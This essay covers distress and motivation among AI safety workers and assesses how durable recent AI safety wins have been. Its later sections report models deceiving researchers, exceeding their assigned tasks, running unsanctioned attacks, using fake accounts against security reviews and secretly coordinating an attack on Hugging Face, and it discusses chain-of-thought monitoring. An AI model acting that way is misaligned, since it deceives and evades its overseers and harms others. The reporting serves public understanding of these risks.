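Many people trying to enter AI safety live far from the San Francisco Bay Area and the field's other hubs. One of them, an early-career newcomer who writes on LessWrong as makataomu (2026), wrote in *Mental health on the (AI) periphery* that they had neglected their mental health and repeatedly mistaken signs of trouble for failures of discipline or productivity. They warned that such signs are even harder to recognize in some cultures.

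This account could support either explanation. makataomu had limited access to AI safety networks and was still trying to get in, which fits the job explanation. They also put off writing the post for about six months, partly because they believed timelines were short, which suggests that this belief made looking after oneself seem less worthwhile. But they had been prone to depressive feelings and low self-esteem for many years. Such illness can come before both the belief and the job search, and makataomu's own advice was to do something about the illness.

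Isolation also makes it harder to keep a sense of proportion. Chang has nobody nearby to talk to about AI safety, and when he brings up alignment at his aunt's birthday party, his family are mildly curious and then lose interest. People in the Bay Area can have the opposite problem. They may work on AI safety all day, discuss it over lunch, and go home to housemates who work on it too. Moving there could end Chang's loneliness but make it even harder for him to stop thinking about AI safety.

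A newcomer who commented on the therapist's post found the community less supportive than other technical fields. The commenter thought critics can easily pick apart any piece of work because nobody has a great solution to alignment. In other fields, people can feel useful without doing anything groundbreaking. The danger and the job are hard to separate here, because the unsolved problem also makes it hard for people to tell whether they are good at the work.

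### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations make different predictions, even though both could be partly true.

| Comparison | If the danger does most of the harm | If the job does most of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Similar jobs, different beliefs | More distress among people with a high p(doom) or short timelines | Little difference |
| Similar beliefs, different contracts | Little difference | More distress among people on short contracts |
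| Before and after frightening news about AI | Distress rises, even among permanent staff | Little change |
| Before and after getting a permanent job | Little change | Distress falls |

Nobody has published a test of whether distress in AI safety tracks p(doom) or job security. A survey to test this would need more respondents than Clearer Thinking's. For example, if 25% of permanent staff and 45% of temporary staff were badly distressed, researchers would need about 90 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

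Beliefs about AI also affect which jobs people take, which makes the two explanations harder to separate. Someone who thinks everyone could die by 2030 is probably more willing to quit a stable job for a ten-week fellowship, so alarming beliefs and insecure work will often go together. One way around this is to compare fellowship applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out. The two groups presumably have similar beliefs about AI, but only one has work. If the people who missed out were much more distressed a few months later, that would support the job explanation, though some of the difference might just be disappointment at being rejected.

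The two causes may also interact. A manager who sees AI risk as an emergency may tolerate bad working conditions for her staff, and the staff may accept contracts they would refuse anywhere else. They would have left for better jobs if they didn't believe the risk was so urgent, and they might have coped with that belief if their working conditions had been better. If the distress depends on both causes in this way, it makes little sense to ask what percentage each one contributes.

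Some of the distress might also come from the speed of change. Willison (2026) quoted Tom Dale, who said in February that nearly every software engineer he had talked to was having some degree of mental health crisis. Dale thought anxiety about losing jobs was only part of it, and described cognitive overload from living through such rapid change. This is one person's impression, but AI safety researchers who use the same tools every day might feel the same overload even if they had permanent jobs and a low p(doom).

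### What celebrating a win could and couldn't fix

Suppose two people at a small policy organization go to a party for SB 53. One thinks that nothing the group does can matter. At the party he learns that a few people with a modest budget helped change the law, and he may well come back to work with more energy. The other is on a three-month contract that ends in March. She might enjoy the party and feel less lonely, but on Monday she still has to write another application. She could even feel worse if everyone is celebrating the success of an organization that can't afford to keep her.

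A funder could help her by paying for longer posts. The money for twelve three-month fellowships would support three people for a year at the same rate of pay. Nine fewer people would get a chance to try the work, which would be a serious loss if the field badly needs new talent, but the three who got posts could stop applying for a while. Bene argues that a structural problem can be fixed in one place, whereas the cost of supporting individuals grows with the number who need it. If insecurity is the main cause of the distress, that is a strong reason to start with contracts.

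Longer contracts would help Bella much less, because she is afraid of what AI will do and doesn't know how long she has. A director could ask the members of a demoralized team whether another year of funding would make them feel better before planning a party for them.

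## Can people keep working when they expect to fail?

On April 1, 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity", an essay for researchers who think AI will kill everyone whatever they do. He declared that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, or even put up much of a fight. He suggested that, because survival was out of reach, people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity. He counted his own organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), among those that had failed.

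The post is bleak, exasperated and often funny. At the end, Yudkowsky lets readers who can't bear it believe it was an April Fool's joke. A colleague at MIRI later explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that only the title and the closing exchange were jokes.

Yudkowsky's idea of dignity was that people should do whatever most improves the odds of survival and take pride in the improvement, rather than let their feelings depend on whether humanity is saved. One of his examples is research into what goes on inside AI models. He expected that, at best, it would let someone warn a company's managers that their system might be planning to deceive them, and that the managers would carry on. He still thought this was better than nobody having looked. And if he turned out to be wrong about AI in a way that made the problem easier, people who had done that research would be better prepared to take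 advantage.

Much of the post warns against desperate plans. Someone who thinks everyone is doomed can feel he has nothing left to lose and justify almost anything, such as lying to supporters about how much hope there is. Yudkowsky argued that such schemes usually do harm because they waste resources and destroy the trust that people would need if a real opportunity appeared. He also saw no sense in giving up his ethics for a plan that would fail anyway.

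### Progress measured in bits

Yudkowsky measured dignity in log-odds. If p is the chance of survival, the odds are p/(1 − p). The log-odds in bits are the base-2 logarithm of the odds, so each doubling of the odds adds one bit.

- Going from 1% to 2% raises the odds from 1:99 to 2:98 and the log-odds from −6.63 to −5.61, a gain of about 1.0 bit.
- Going from 50% to 51% raises the odds from 1:1 to 51:49 and the log-odds from 0 to 0.06, a gain of about 0.06 bits.

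Both steps add one percentage point, but the first adds nearly 18 times as many bits.

A pessimist who thinks in percentages may see no point in a project that raises the chance of survival from 0.01% to 0.02%, because both numbers round to zero. If she counts in bits instead, she gets as much credit for it as for doubling the odds from 1%, so she can have a good year without believing she will win. Bits also add up, so seven projects that each doubled the odds would raise the chance of survival from 1% to 56%. Yudkowsky agreed that enough dignity would amount to survival, but told readers not to get their hopes up.

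Bits are a bad guide to how many of the world's eight billion lives a project saves, though, because the value of one bit depends heavily on the starting point.

| Chance of survival before | After one more bit | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.8 million |
| 1% | 1.98% | 78 million |
| 50% | 66.7% | 1.3 billion |
| 99% | 99.5% | 40 million |

Measuring progress in bits does no harm when a person compares two projects from the same starting point and knows what each would achieve, because the one that adds more bits also adds more percentage points. She can go wrong when she averages bits across situations she is unsure about. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that humanity's odds of survival are 1%, and a 20% chance that they are 50%. One project adds a full bit in the 1% case and nothing in the other. A second project adds half a bit in the 50% case and nothing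 in the other. The first adds more bits on average, 0.8 compared with 0.1, but it raises the overall chance of survival by only about 0.8 percentage points, while the second raises it by about 1.7. If she chooses by average bits, she gives up more than half of the lives she could expect to save.

Yudkowsky seems to have used bits for morale and probabilities for planning, including deciding how hard to work. He wrote that he had fought hardest, and partly burned himself out, when survival looked like roughly an even chance, because effort mattered most then. By 2022 he was taking some time off and trying a little less hard. That reasoning makes sense only in terms of probability, because a small gain in log-odds raises the chance of survival about 25 times as much at 50% as at 1%, but is the same number of bits at either point. Using both measures this way is reasonable, but a reader who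 knows only the slogan could easily confuse them.

His colleagues didn't all share his estimate either. In a survey about a year before the post, five MIRI researchers estimated the chance of failure at between 66% and 98%. A project worth one bit would raise the chance of survival by about 17 percentage points on the most optimistic researcher's estimate and about 2 on the most pessimistic one's.

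### Looking for a way to win

The post drew more than 500 comments, and readers reacted in opposite ways. One said it had helped convince them to try to solve alignment themselves, while another said it had brought them to tears. A third said the framing amounted to giving up and doubted that they would fight nearly as hard for dignity as for a future they wanted. Ladish had just spoken to a leading alignment researcher who had lost motivation because Yudkowsky kept saying that every plan would fail. People who comment on such a post aren't typical, but their reactions show that no single framing motivates everyone.

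Ladish's card player comes from Magic: The Gathering, where an "out" is a draw that could still save a losing player. A player who is far behind will probably just lose more slowly if she tries to limit the damage. She does better to work out which cards could save her and play as if one of them is coming. If two of the 40 cards left in her deck would save her, she has a 5% chance of drawing one next, and she should arrange everything else so that either card wins.

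He thought this was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's with a different mindset. "Dying with dignity" made him picture a terminally ill patient who had stopped fighting, while "playing to your outs" suggested someone careful and engaged.

Commenters objected that a Magic player can know what is in her deck, but nobody has a list of the ways humanity could survive AI. Someone who stakes everything on the one way she can think of may ruin others she never noticed. Another commenter doubted that the advice would work for a whole community, because a hundred people without shared leadership would pursue different strategies and get in each other's way. For example, one group might attack an AI company in the press while another tried to negotiate safety commitments with it.

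Ladish admitted that he didn't know of any outs and said that people might have to spend most of their time looking for them. He also distinguished between betting on a comfortable long shot and working on something that humanity must get right to survive, even if the rest of the plan may never succeed. These points answer much of the objection, but they also make the advice less exciting, because people who don't know what could save humanity can only do generally useful work and keep looking.

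### Substitutes for hope

*Fighting without hope* (2023), an essay by Akash, separates three things that usually go together: thinking a plan is likely to work ("epistemic hope"), feeling good about it ("emotional hope"), and putting in effort. Alice gives her plan an 80% chance of working, feels good about it and works hard. Bob gives his less than 10%, but he is proud to be attempting something so difficult and works hard too. Carol also gives hers less than 10% and feels frustrated and hopeless, but she works just as hard as the other two.

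Akash's epistemic hope is closer to what philosophers call optimism. In those terms, Bob and Carol have hope without optimism, and Carol also gets no pleasure from the work.

Akash listed ten things that had helped when hope was low. Several involved other people, such as spending time with colleagues he admired or thinking of Irena Sendler, who smuggled Jewish children out of the Warsaw ghetto. He also listed curiosity, the pleasure of understanding something new, and the reminder that a small chance of preventing a catastrophe can still be worth a great deal. One reader added that most soldiers fight for the people next to them rather than for ideals. Another ranks the options once, picks the best, and then almost never thinks about the chance of success again unless major new information arrives.

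That last habit separates deciding from working. A researcher needs to think about probabilities when she chooses between projects, but not while she debugs her code. She may then miss the point at which the project stops being worthwhile, so she needs some way of noticing important news.

Bob and Carol are made up, though Akash knew people like Bob and sometimes felt like each of them. The examples make it believable that people can work hard without optimism, but they don't show how common this is or how long it lasts. People who gave their plans a 10% chance, lost heart and changed careers probably weren't reading the forum when Akash asked for suggestions.

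Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, had already suggested another approach in an essay that Ladish drew on. Soares thinks many people have an internal gauge of how grim things are and feel obliged to match it to the state of the world. But the gauge has perhaps a dozen settings, and the world has billions of people and so much suffering that an accurate gauge would stay at its maximum for a lifetime. Soares advised people to set it by their current task instead, becoming more serious when the work gets hard and relaxing when they can rest, so that they could acknowledge the danger in the morning and still enjoy a picnic in the afternoon.

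Some people worry that this means ignoring the danger. In an older essay, Yudkowsky defended sadness as a rational response to terrible events, and it would be odd to feel nothing about the possible death of everyone. But grief doesn't have to be constant. Spencer Greenberg pointed out in the 80,000 Hours interview that a few days after a loved one dies, people find themselves eating breakfast without thinking about the death, though the sadness may overwhelm them again that afternoon. He thinks emotions come in waves because someone who felt them constantly at full strength couldn't function.

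### What Yudkowsky and Soares did next

Many readers thought Yudkowsky had given up. *I wanna Gandalf here*, a post by someone who had also watched him on the Bankless podcast, shares that impression and appeals to the example of Gandalf, who kept going in *The Lord of the Rings* when there was only a glimmer of hope. But Yudkowsky and Soares kept working and changed their approach. In 2022 Yudkowsky had written that getting people to listen wasn't the main problem, because if the most careful companies held back, a less careful one would destroy the world a year or so later. MIRI's 2024 strategy update put policy and communications ahead of research.

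In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that people would by default lose control of any superhuman AI they built. Soares still thought that AI systems that didn't care about people would tend to kill them as a side effect of using the world's resources, as he told the Clearer Thinking podcast. Yet chapter 14 is titled "Where There's Life, There's Hope", and reviewers at Ethics Unwrapped, an educational site run by the University of Texas, found the two men more optimistic than the reviewers were about delaying superintelligence until it was safe. In its 2025 fundraiser, MIRI told supporters that it intended to try things unlike anything it had done before.

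Two of the best-known pessimists in the field worked for years while expecting to fail. But they are weak evidence that people can work without any hope, because by 2025 they had a plan that they thought governments could carry out. They may have given up hope in technical research and found some in politics. Fame, a salary and an audience probably also helped them keep working, and a newcomer with the same p(doom) has none of these.

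In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025), Yudkowsky described how he copes. He thinks the character who goes mad as the world ends is a cliché, and he refuses to play the part. He reminds himself that the end of the world isn't about him. He also simply decides to stay sane, which for him means not telling himself that he will break down when things get worse. He expected almost nobody to be able to copy these methods and urged readers to find their own.

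Raymond Arnold commented that he had asked for the post because Yudkowsky's earlier advice of this kind had helped him see that he could choose not to be melodramatic. Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, thought the harder problem was knowing what a sensible response to the end of the world would be. Someone who has always wanted to leave a mark on the world won't know what to do if the world is going to end. One reply suggested staying still and dying quietly as a minimum plan, to be replaced by anything better. A person who followed that plan would be sane by this standard but would get nothing done. Yudkowsky's methods may keep people calm, but people also need a reason to work.

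### Acting for the worlds where it matters

Greenberg told Luisa Rodriguez that anyone certain of doom is overconfident, and that anyone who isn't certain has something to hope for and work on. Rodriguez divides the possibilities into worlds where humanity is doomed from the start, worlds where AI was never a serious danger, and worlds where people's efforts could change the outcome. She feels sad about the first group but acts as if she lives in the third, because that is the only one where she can help.

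This is a sound reason to do the work, even for people who think humanity will probably die. Suppose a small team believes there is a 70% chance of unavoidable doom, a 20% chance that all will be well anyway, and a 10% chance that the outcome depends on work like theirs. If their project would raise the chance of survival by a tenth of a percentage point in that last case, it raises the overall chance by one in 10,000, or 800,000 lives in expectation.

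The point about overconfidence refutes fewer people than it seems to, because almost nobody claims to be certain. Yudkowsky's 0% was a figure of speech, as his colleague explained, and someone who puts the chance of doom at 99.9% can agree with Greenberg and stay just as gloomy. The point is more useful against someone who estimates a 1% chance of survival from a single theory of how AI will develop. If she allows a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and thinks survival would then be 30% likely, her overall estimate rises to about 4%. Yudkowsky warned that surprises in difficult engineering usually make things worse. But a surprise can lower a 1% chance by at most one percentage point, and could raise it by far more.

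Even a sound estimate may not help someone who despairs of her own contribution, and Greenberg's argument won't necessarily make anyone feel like working. The team above expects its project to have a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a difference, and its members will probably never find out whether it did. They might agree that the expected value is enormous and still struggle to start work. Greenberg doesn't rely on argument alone. He noted that one of the most effective treatments for depression has patients schedule activities they used to enjoy, without first settling whether anything matters.

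Rodriguez's approach also can't settle how much of their life someone should give to the work. A father's weekend with his children is worth something in all three kinds of world, and perhaps most in the one where they have little time left. If he planned everything for the worlds where his work matters, he would ignore what that weekend is worth in the others.

Fear can also distort planning. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that superintelligence arrives in three years and a 20% chance that it takes fifteen. A ten-year research program would add five percentage points to the chance of survival if there is time to finish it, and nothing otherwise, so it is worth one point on average. Better monitoring of current models would add two points either way, so she should choose monitoring. But if the three-year scenario frightens her so much that she writes it off as hopeless,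 she will plan for the fifteen-year one, where the research program looks better by five points to two. Rodriguez's rule makes this mistake easy, because she has to decide for herself which scenarios are hopeless. The rule doesn't call for the mistake, though, since she can help in the three-year scenario too.

Yudkowsky worried about people who meet one discouraging fact, assume it away because they would be doomed otherwise, and then do the same with the next. If three independent assumptions each have a 20% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 0.8%. With five, it is about 0.03%. He thought people could justify staking everything on an improbable assumption at most once. Rodriguez makes only one assumption, that the problem can be solved, and it is compatible with many different plans. She avoids this problem as long as she doesn't also assume that a favorite scheme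 will work and that the deadline will be convenient.

### Feeling well and carrying on

In *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, Scammell and DivineMango (2022) collected posts about facing possible doom, and they added many more in April 2023. They sorted the main positions into two groups, one about emotional orientation and wellbeing and the other about determination and decisiveness.

In the first group, Valentine tells frightened readers that if rushing around won't solve the problem, their bodies are reacting to an emergency that isn't there. Duncan Sabien suggests that people define victory as having done the best they could with what they had, so that they wouldn't be failures even if humanity went extinct. Anna Salamon argues that most people shouldn't work to exhaustion over AI, because their help will still be needed later.

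The writers in the second group are more combative. John Wentworth sees a terrifying problem with no clear solution as a challenge worthy of him. Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, insists that no theorem requires rational people to be downcast because they expect a terrible future. Holden Karnofsky, who fits less neatly, describes a mixture of urgency, confusion and hesitance, and recommends that people take robustly good actions and otherwise get ready to help.

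Scammell and DivineMango put "Death with Dignity" in the wellbeing group and Ladish's reply in the determination group, although Ladish thought the two strategies were identical. The placement makes sense if the groups reflect what readers want from a post. Some want relief from suffering and others want motivation to work, and the same advice can provide one without the other. A person who takes Valentine's advice might sleep better and then decide to leave the field. Someone inspired by Wentworth might take on an impossible problem and be exhausted within months.

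The compilers' own ideal is wellbeing that would survive even if the chance of solving alignment fell to zero. That would be wonderful to have, but it is a poor test of motivation, since at zero there would be no point in working on alignment. Whether this advice makes people feel better is a separate question from whether they are still doing useful work a year later. The compilation doesn't provide enough evidence to settle either, because it gathers what writers believe worked for them. Its editors also warn that what helps one person may harm another.

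### Does effort require hope?

Effort doesn't logically require optimism, because a small chance of success can justify a project. If success is the only reason for the work, a person needs only enough hope to believe success is possible. People also have other reasons. An engineer might publish a warning that she expects everyone to ignore because she thinks people deserve the truth, and that reason would hold even if humanity had no chance of survival.

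People seem to differ in whether they can keep working when they expect to fail. Akash describes people who work hard on plans they expect to fail. Yudkowsky eased off when the odds worsened, and Ladish's acquaintance lost motivation after hearing that every plan was doomed. Nobody has counted how many people in the field react each way. Laboratory experiments on motivation may show how people usually respond to a distant goal, but few involve a goal that participants think they will probably die without reaching.

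Working on the risk may also make people more hopeful. When Greenberg's team asked how hard the work had been on people's mental health, a couple of respondents complained that the question didn't let them say it had helped. Hopelessness had been one of their biggest problems, and working on the risk had largely resolved it. If that is common, a newcomer who waits to feel hopeful before she starts is putting off work that could make her more hopeful. But people who grew more hopeless from the work may have quit before the survey.

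Researchers could study whether people keep working when they expect to fail by following a few hundred newcomers to AI safety for two years. Every few months, they would ask participants how likely they think their plans are to work and, separately, how they feel about them. The most relevant participants would be those who initially put their odds below 10%. If those who enjoy the work stay and the others leave, enjoyment probably matters more to persistence than expecting to succeed.

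## Which interim wins has AI safety had, and did they last?

People who keep working at long odds will sooner or later want to know whether the work has achieved anything. The AI safety community can point to laws, company commitments and research results, but some have held up much better than others. Three questions help to tell them apart:

- Does the win change what developers must do, or only what they say they will do?
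- Can anyone outside the company enforce it?
- Has it survived pressure from competitors, politicians or investors?

These tests measure how solid a win is, not how much danger it removes. A law that passes all three could barely lower the risk, and a company could prevent a disaster by holding back a model even if that decision fails all three. The table shows how five cases stood in early December 2026.

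| Interim win | Does it change what developers must do? | Can outsiders enforce it? | Has it survived pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | Only at Anthropic, while it lasted | No | No, Anthropic dropped it in February 2026 |
| "Pacing the Frontier", a letter from employees that companies endorsed | No | No | Partly. Anthropic has slowed down, but OpenAI released a stronger model in November |
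| OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra | No | No | For seven weeks, until OpenAI released a successor |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 | Yes, from January 2027 | Yes, with fines in New York and independent audits in Illinois | So far, but Congress could override them |
| The White House accord | No, it is voluntary | No | Too early to tell, because the first deadlines fall on December 31 |

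### Promises to slow down

Anthropic once pledged to pause if it didn't have adequate safeguards. The 2024 plan that Chan describes in *Have we already lost?* relied on voluntary commitments, and this pledge was about as strong as such a commitment could be. But it was part of Anthropic's own policy, so the company was free to change it and did so in February 2026.

In July 2026 employees published the letter "Pacing the Frontier", and companies endorsed it. No one can enforce an endorsement, so what companies did afterwards is a better measure of the letter's effect.

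On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also postponed the early training of its next model from November to January and will now wait 14 days before using newly trained AI to research future models. Anthropic is using the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and protect its models from theft. Amodei said the delays had been expensive and that the postponement was a precaution, not a response to a particular safety problem.

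Anthropic paused nine months after dropping its promise to do so. The pause is better evidence of the company's intentions than any endorsement, because it cost money. But it is harder for outsiders to plan around than the old pledge, because they don't know what would make Anthropic pause again or for how long. Anthropic had also gone public 11 days before the pause, and its new shareholders may not tolerate many such delays. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15. The framework could make the company's behavior more predictable.

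Anthropic also sets itself smaller goals with target dates, and it has met at least one of them early. In February it aimed to build a method that would match everyone in its bug bounty program at finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The program pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of success by January 2027, but its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as complete on October 6. This is a real technical achievement, though Anthropic both chose the goal and judged the result. It also concerns people misusing AI, so it does little to reassure someone who mainly fears that AI will escape human control.

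### The model that OpenAI held back

In late September 2026, OpenAI canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to be much better at working without human help. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and to act beyond its assigned tasks. According to the Hungarian report *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (Origo, 2026), OpenAI had designed the model not to give up easily when it met an obstacle. That persistence made it more useful but probably also more prone to breaking rules.

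Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for telling users what it had done. People worried about AI have long wanted companies to give up a launch when they dislike what they find in testing, as OpenAI did here.

On November 17 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had briefly paused training its most capable systems and only recently resumed, after cutting off the models' internet access. The model reached OpenAI's "critical" level of cybersecurity risk, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian report. It was also the first model OpenAI had released to the public with a "high" rating for self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI development.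 OpenAI responded with more monitoring and stricter filters.

If OpenAI used those seven weeks to fix the deception, the cancellation worked. Even then, the public got a model that could speed up AI development more than any OpenAI had released before. OpenAI also has no obligation to cancel the next release if its tests go badly again.

It is also hard to tell whether OpenAI's models are becoming better behaved. According to Origo, OpenAI reported in its documentation that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, respected more safety restrictions overall than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But in simulated tests run by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra developed and tested an unsanctioned attack 38.8% of the time, more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI cancels its latest chatbot* (2026), published by the conservative outlet TheBlaze, adds that some attacks continued after the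 testers told the model which parts of the environment to work on.

### The state laws

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 do best on the three tests. Both take effect at the start of 2027. The New York law's strictest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million whose models take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. They must:

- publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year
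- publish a report on each new model when they release it or before
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury
- send the state a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

The last duty matters because a company can use a powerful model for months before selling it. SB 315 has similar requirements and adds independent compliance audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

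New York is preparing to enforce its law. It opened a registration portal on November 10, and a week later the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. Governor Kathy Hochul called the state's approach a national model that puts communities above corporations.

Like California's SB 53, the law doesn't stop a company from building something it can't control. The 72-hour reporting period starts when the company determines that an incident has happened or has good reason to believe so, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), so there is no deadline if AI agents hide what they did and nobody notices. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $3 million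 is about two days' revenue, and it would be negligible for OpenAI, which is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

Both laws have also had to survive a year of federal hostility. In December 2025 an executive order told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. Other states' efforts have fared worse:

- Utah's HB 286 would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent, but the White House called it "unfixable" and it died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).
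- Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law while facing lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The privacy group EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports.

A list of wins that includes New York and Illinois but leaves out Utah and Colorado makes state laws look more secure than they are. Utah's bill was defeated, but that may not be final. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, beat a sitting state senator by more than two to one in a primary and plans to bring the bill back.

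Congress is now the main threat to the surviving laws. In June two House members, a Republican and a Democrat, proposed a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Fiefia objected to such a freeze at a panel in December because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The same two members' later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the New York and Illinois laws.

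The November elections improved the state laws' chances of surviving. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and the bill's Democratic author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. Her version would also require audits of AI systems that help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But her Republican co-author hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trump could veto the bill. Even if it passes, someone will have to decide which state laws are weaker than the federal one.

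### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord with Trump on safety controls. They agreed to monitor what their models can do, create internal teams to do this monitoring, work with outside auditors and have an independent committee oversee the teams. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech report.

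The accord got more specific on December 3, when officials met the signatories. The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they also "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by January 31. Some of the controls should stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as happened to Hugging Face in July.

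These dates make the accord easier to check than a general promise, because on January 1 a reporter can ask each company who its auditor is. But a company with no answer faces only embarrassment. Each company also hires its own auditor, who may not want to lose a client. The accord sets no limit on how powerful a model can be, and Trump has said that AI development can't be slowed down.

People could reasonably see the accord as a step toward law or as a substitute for it. At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Yet Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force, which could make it stronger than the state laws. The accord could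 do more harm than good if companies use it for safety-washing or to argue that states needn't regulate them.

### Why Chan answered no

Chan wrote his series in April 2026, after Anthropic dropped its pledge but before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He used "lost" to mean that the community had passed a point after which an AI catastrophe was likely and effectively out of its control.

Chan had grown more pessimistic about the 2024 plan, partly because Trump had been elected, fast AI progress had left less time to carry the plan out, and relations between the US and Europe had worsened. He found some consolation in the last two. Faster progress had produced concrete dangers, such as an Anthropic model that the company held back because people could use it to exploit security flaws, and he thinks people are more reasonable about concrete dangers than abstract ones. Worse relations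 with the US might also make European governments more willing to act against American AI projects. One commenter asked what those governments could do, and suggested that the strongest option might be for the Netherlands to withhold the equipment that chipmakers need.

Chan answered no partly because hardly anyone in AI wants to die, so he expected that no major developer would knowingly launch a superintelligence with the wrong goals. He also noted that most government AI safety institutes and company safety teams had survived, and many had grown. Anthropic had become competitive with OpenAI, so plans that depended on Anthropic having some of the best models had become more plausible.

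His most important technical reason was that improvised safety methods had kept working longer than some people had expected. Models were bad at acting covertly unless someone prompted them to. They had not tried to sabotage the labs' work or shown a coherent drive toward goals of their own. Their chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work, were still fairly honest and useful for monitoring.

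The summer's events weakened these technical grounds, some more than others. The Hugging Face attack was most damaging to the claim about covert action, because the agents had coordinated in secret. It is less direct evidence about sabotage, because the agents attacked another company rather than OpenAI's own research. The UK AI Security Institute's simulations are closer to sabotage, since in some runs GPT-6 Astra used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

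GPT-6.1 Astra's deception is weaker evidence about whether written reasoning is honest. OpenAI objected to what the model told users about its work, but a model can mislead users while its chain of thought is accurate, and a monitor that reads the chain of thought could then catch the lie. Chan also acknowledged active concerns that the honesty of written reasoning was fragile. Astra's deception is a good reason to distrust models' reports, but it doesn't show that monitoring has stopped working.

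A commenter had already questioned whether the absence of sabotage was good news, because if Anthropic had caught its models scheming while they were still weak, it could have published the evidence and made a more convincing case for slowing down than any it had made so far. Something similar happened after July, when the Hugging Face attack led the heads of AI companies to call for a slowdown. Nobody should hope for a frightening failure, but one that does limited damage can help more than another month without incident.

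Chan's political grounds have held up better. He had counted on the American public's distrust of AI, and in a November exit poll more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety. By Chan's definition, the community is losing only if a catastrophe is both likely and out of its control. Events over the summer made a catastrophe look more likely, but the elections and the canceled release suggest that people can still influence what happens.

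### How much of the alignment problem is solved?

In early 2026 a researcher who has followed the field since 2009 estimated that the work of alignment was about 10% done, or perhaps 20%. The researcher started from a diagram by Chris Olah of Anthropic, which shows how hard alignment might be on a scale from trivial to impossible. The points in between are making steam engines safe, the Apollo program, and P versus NP, an unsolved problem in mathematics and computer science.

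The researcher compared the effort spent on AI safety with the effort spent on two earlier projects. Making steam engines safe took roughly 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, and rocketry up to the end of Apollo took about 3.5 million. AI safety had taken between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years since 2001, with a midpoint of about 10,000. After a similar amount of work, engineers had settled much of how to make steam engines safe, while rocket builders were still far from reaching the Moon. Alignment seemed less advanced than steam engine safety had been at that point, but more advanced than rocketry.

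The researcher chose the percentages by gut feeling, informed by the comparison and a long review of recent research. The 10% covers all the work, while the 20% leaves out much of the slow, detailed checking at the end, which AI systems might be able to help with. The two figures therefore aren't the ends of a margin of error, but the researcher was fairly sure that the true figure was below 40%.

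The inputs are uncertain too. AI models produced most of the figures for effort, and their estimates differed widely. One estimate of the work on AI safety was 5,300 to 8,700 person-years and another was 12,000 to 26,000, and the researcher found no clear reason for the gap. If 10% is right, the whole job would take between 36,000 and 270,000 person-years, more than steam engine safety took but much less than Apollo.

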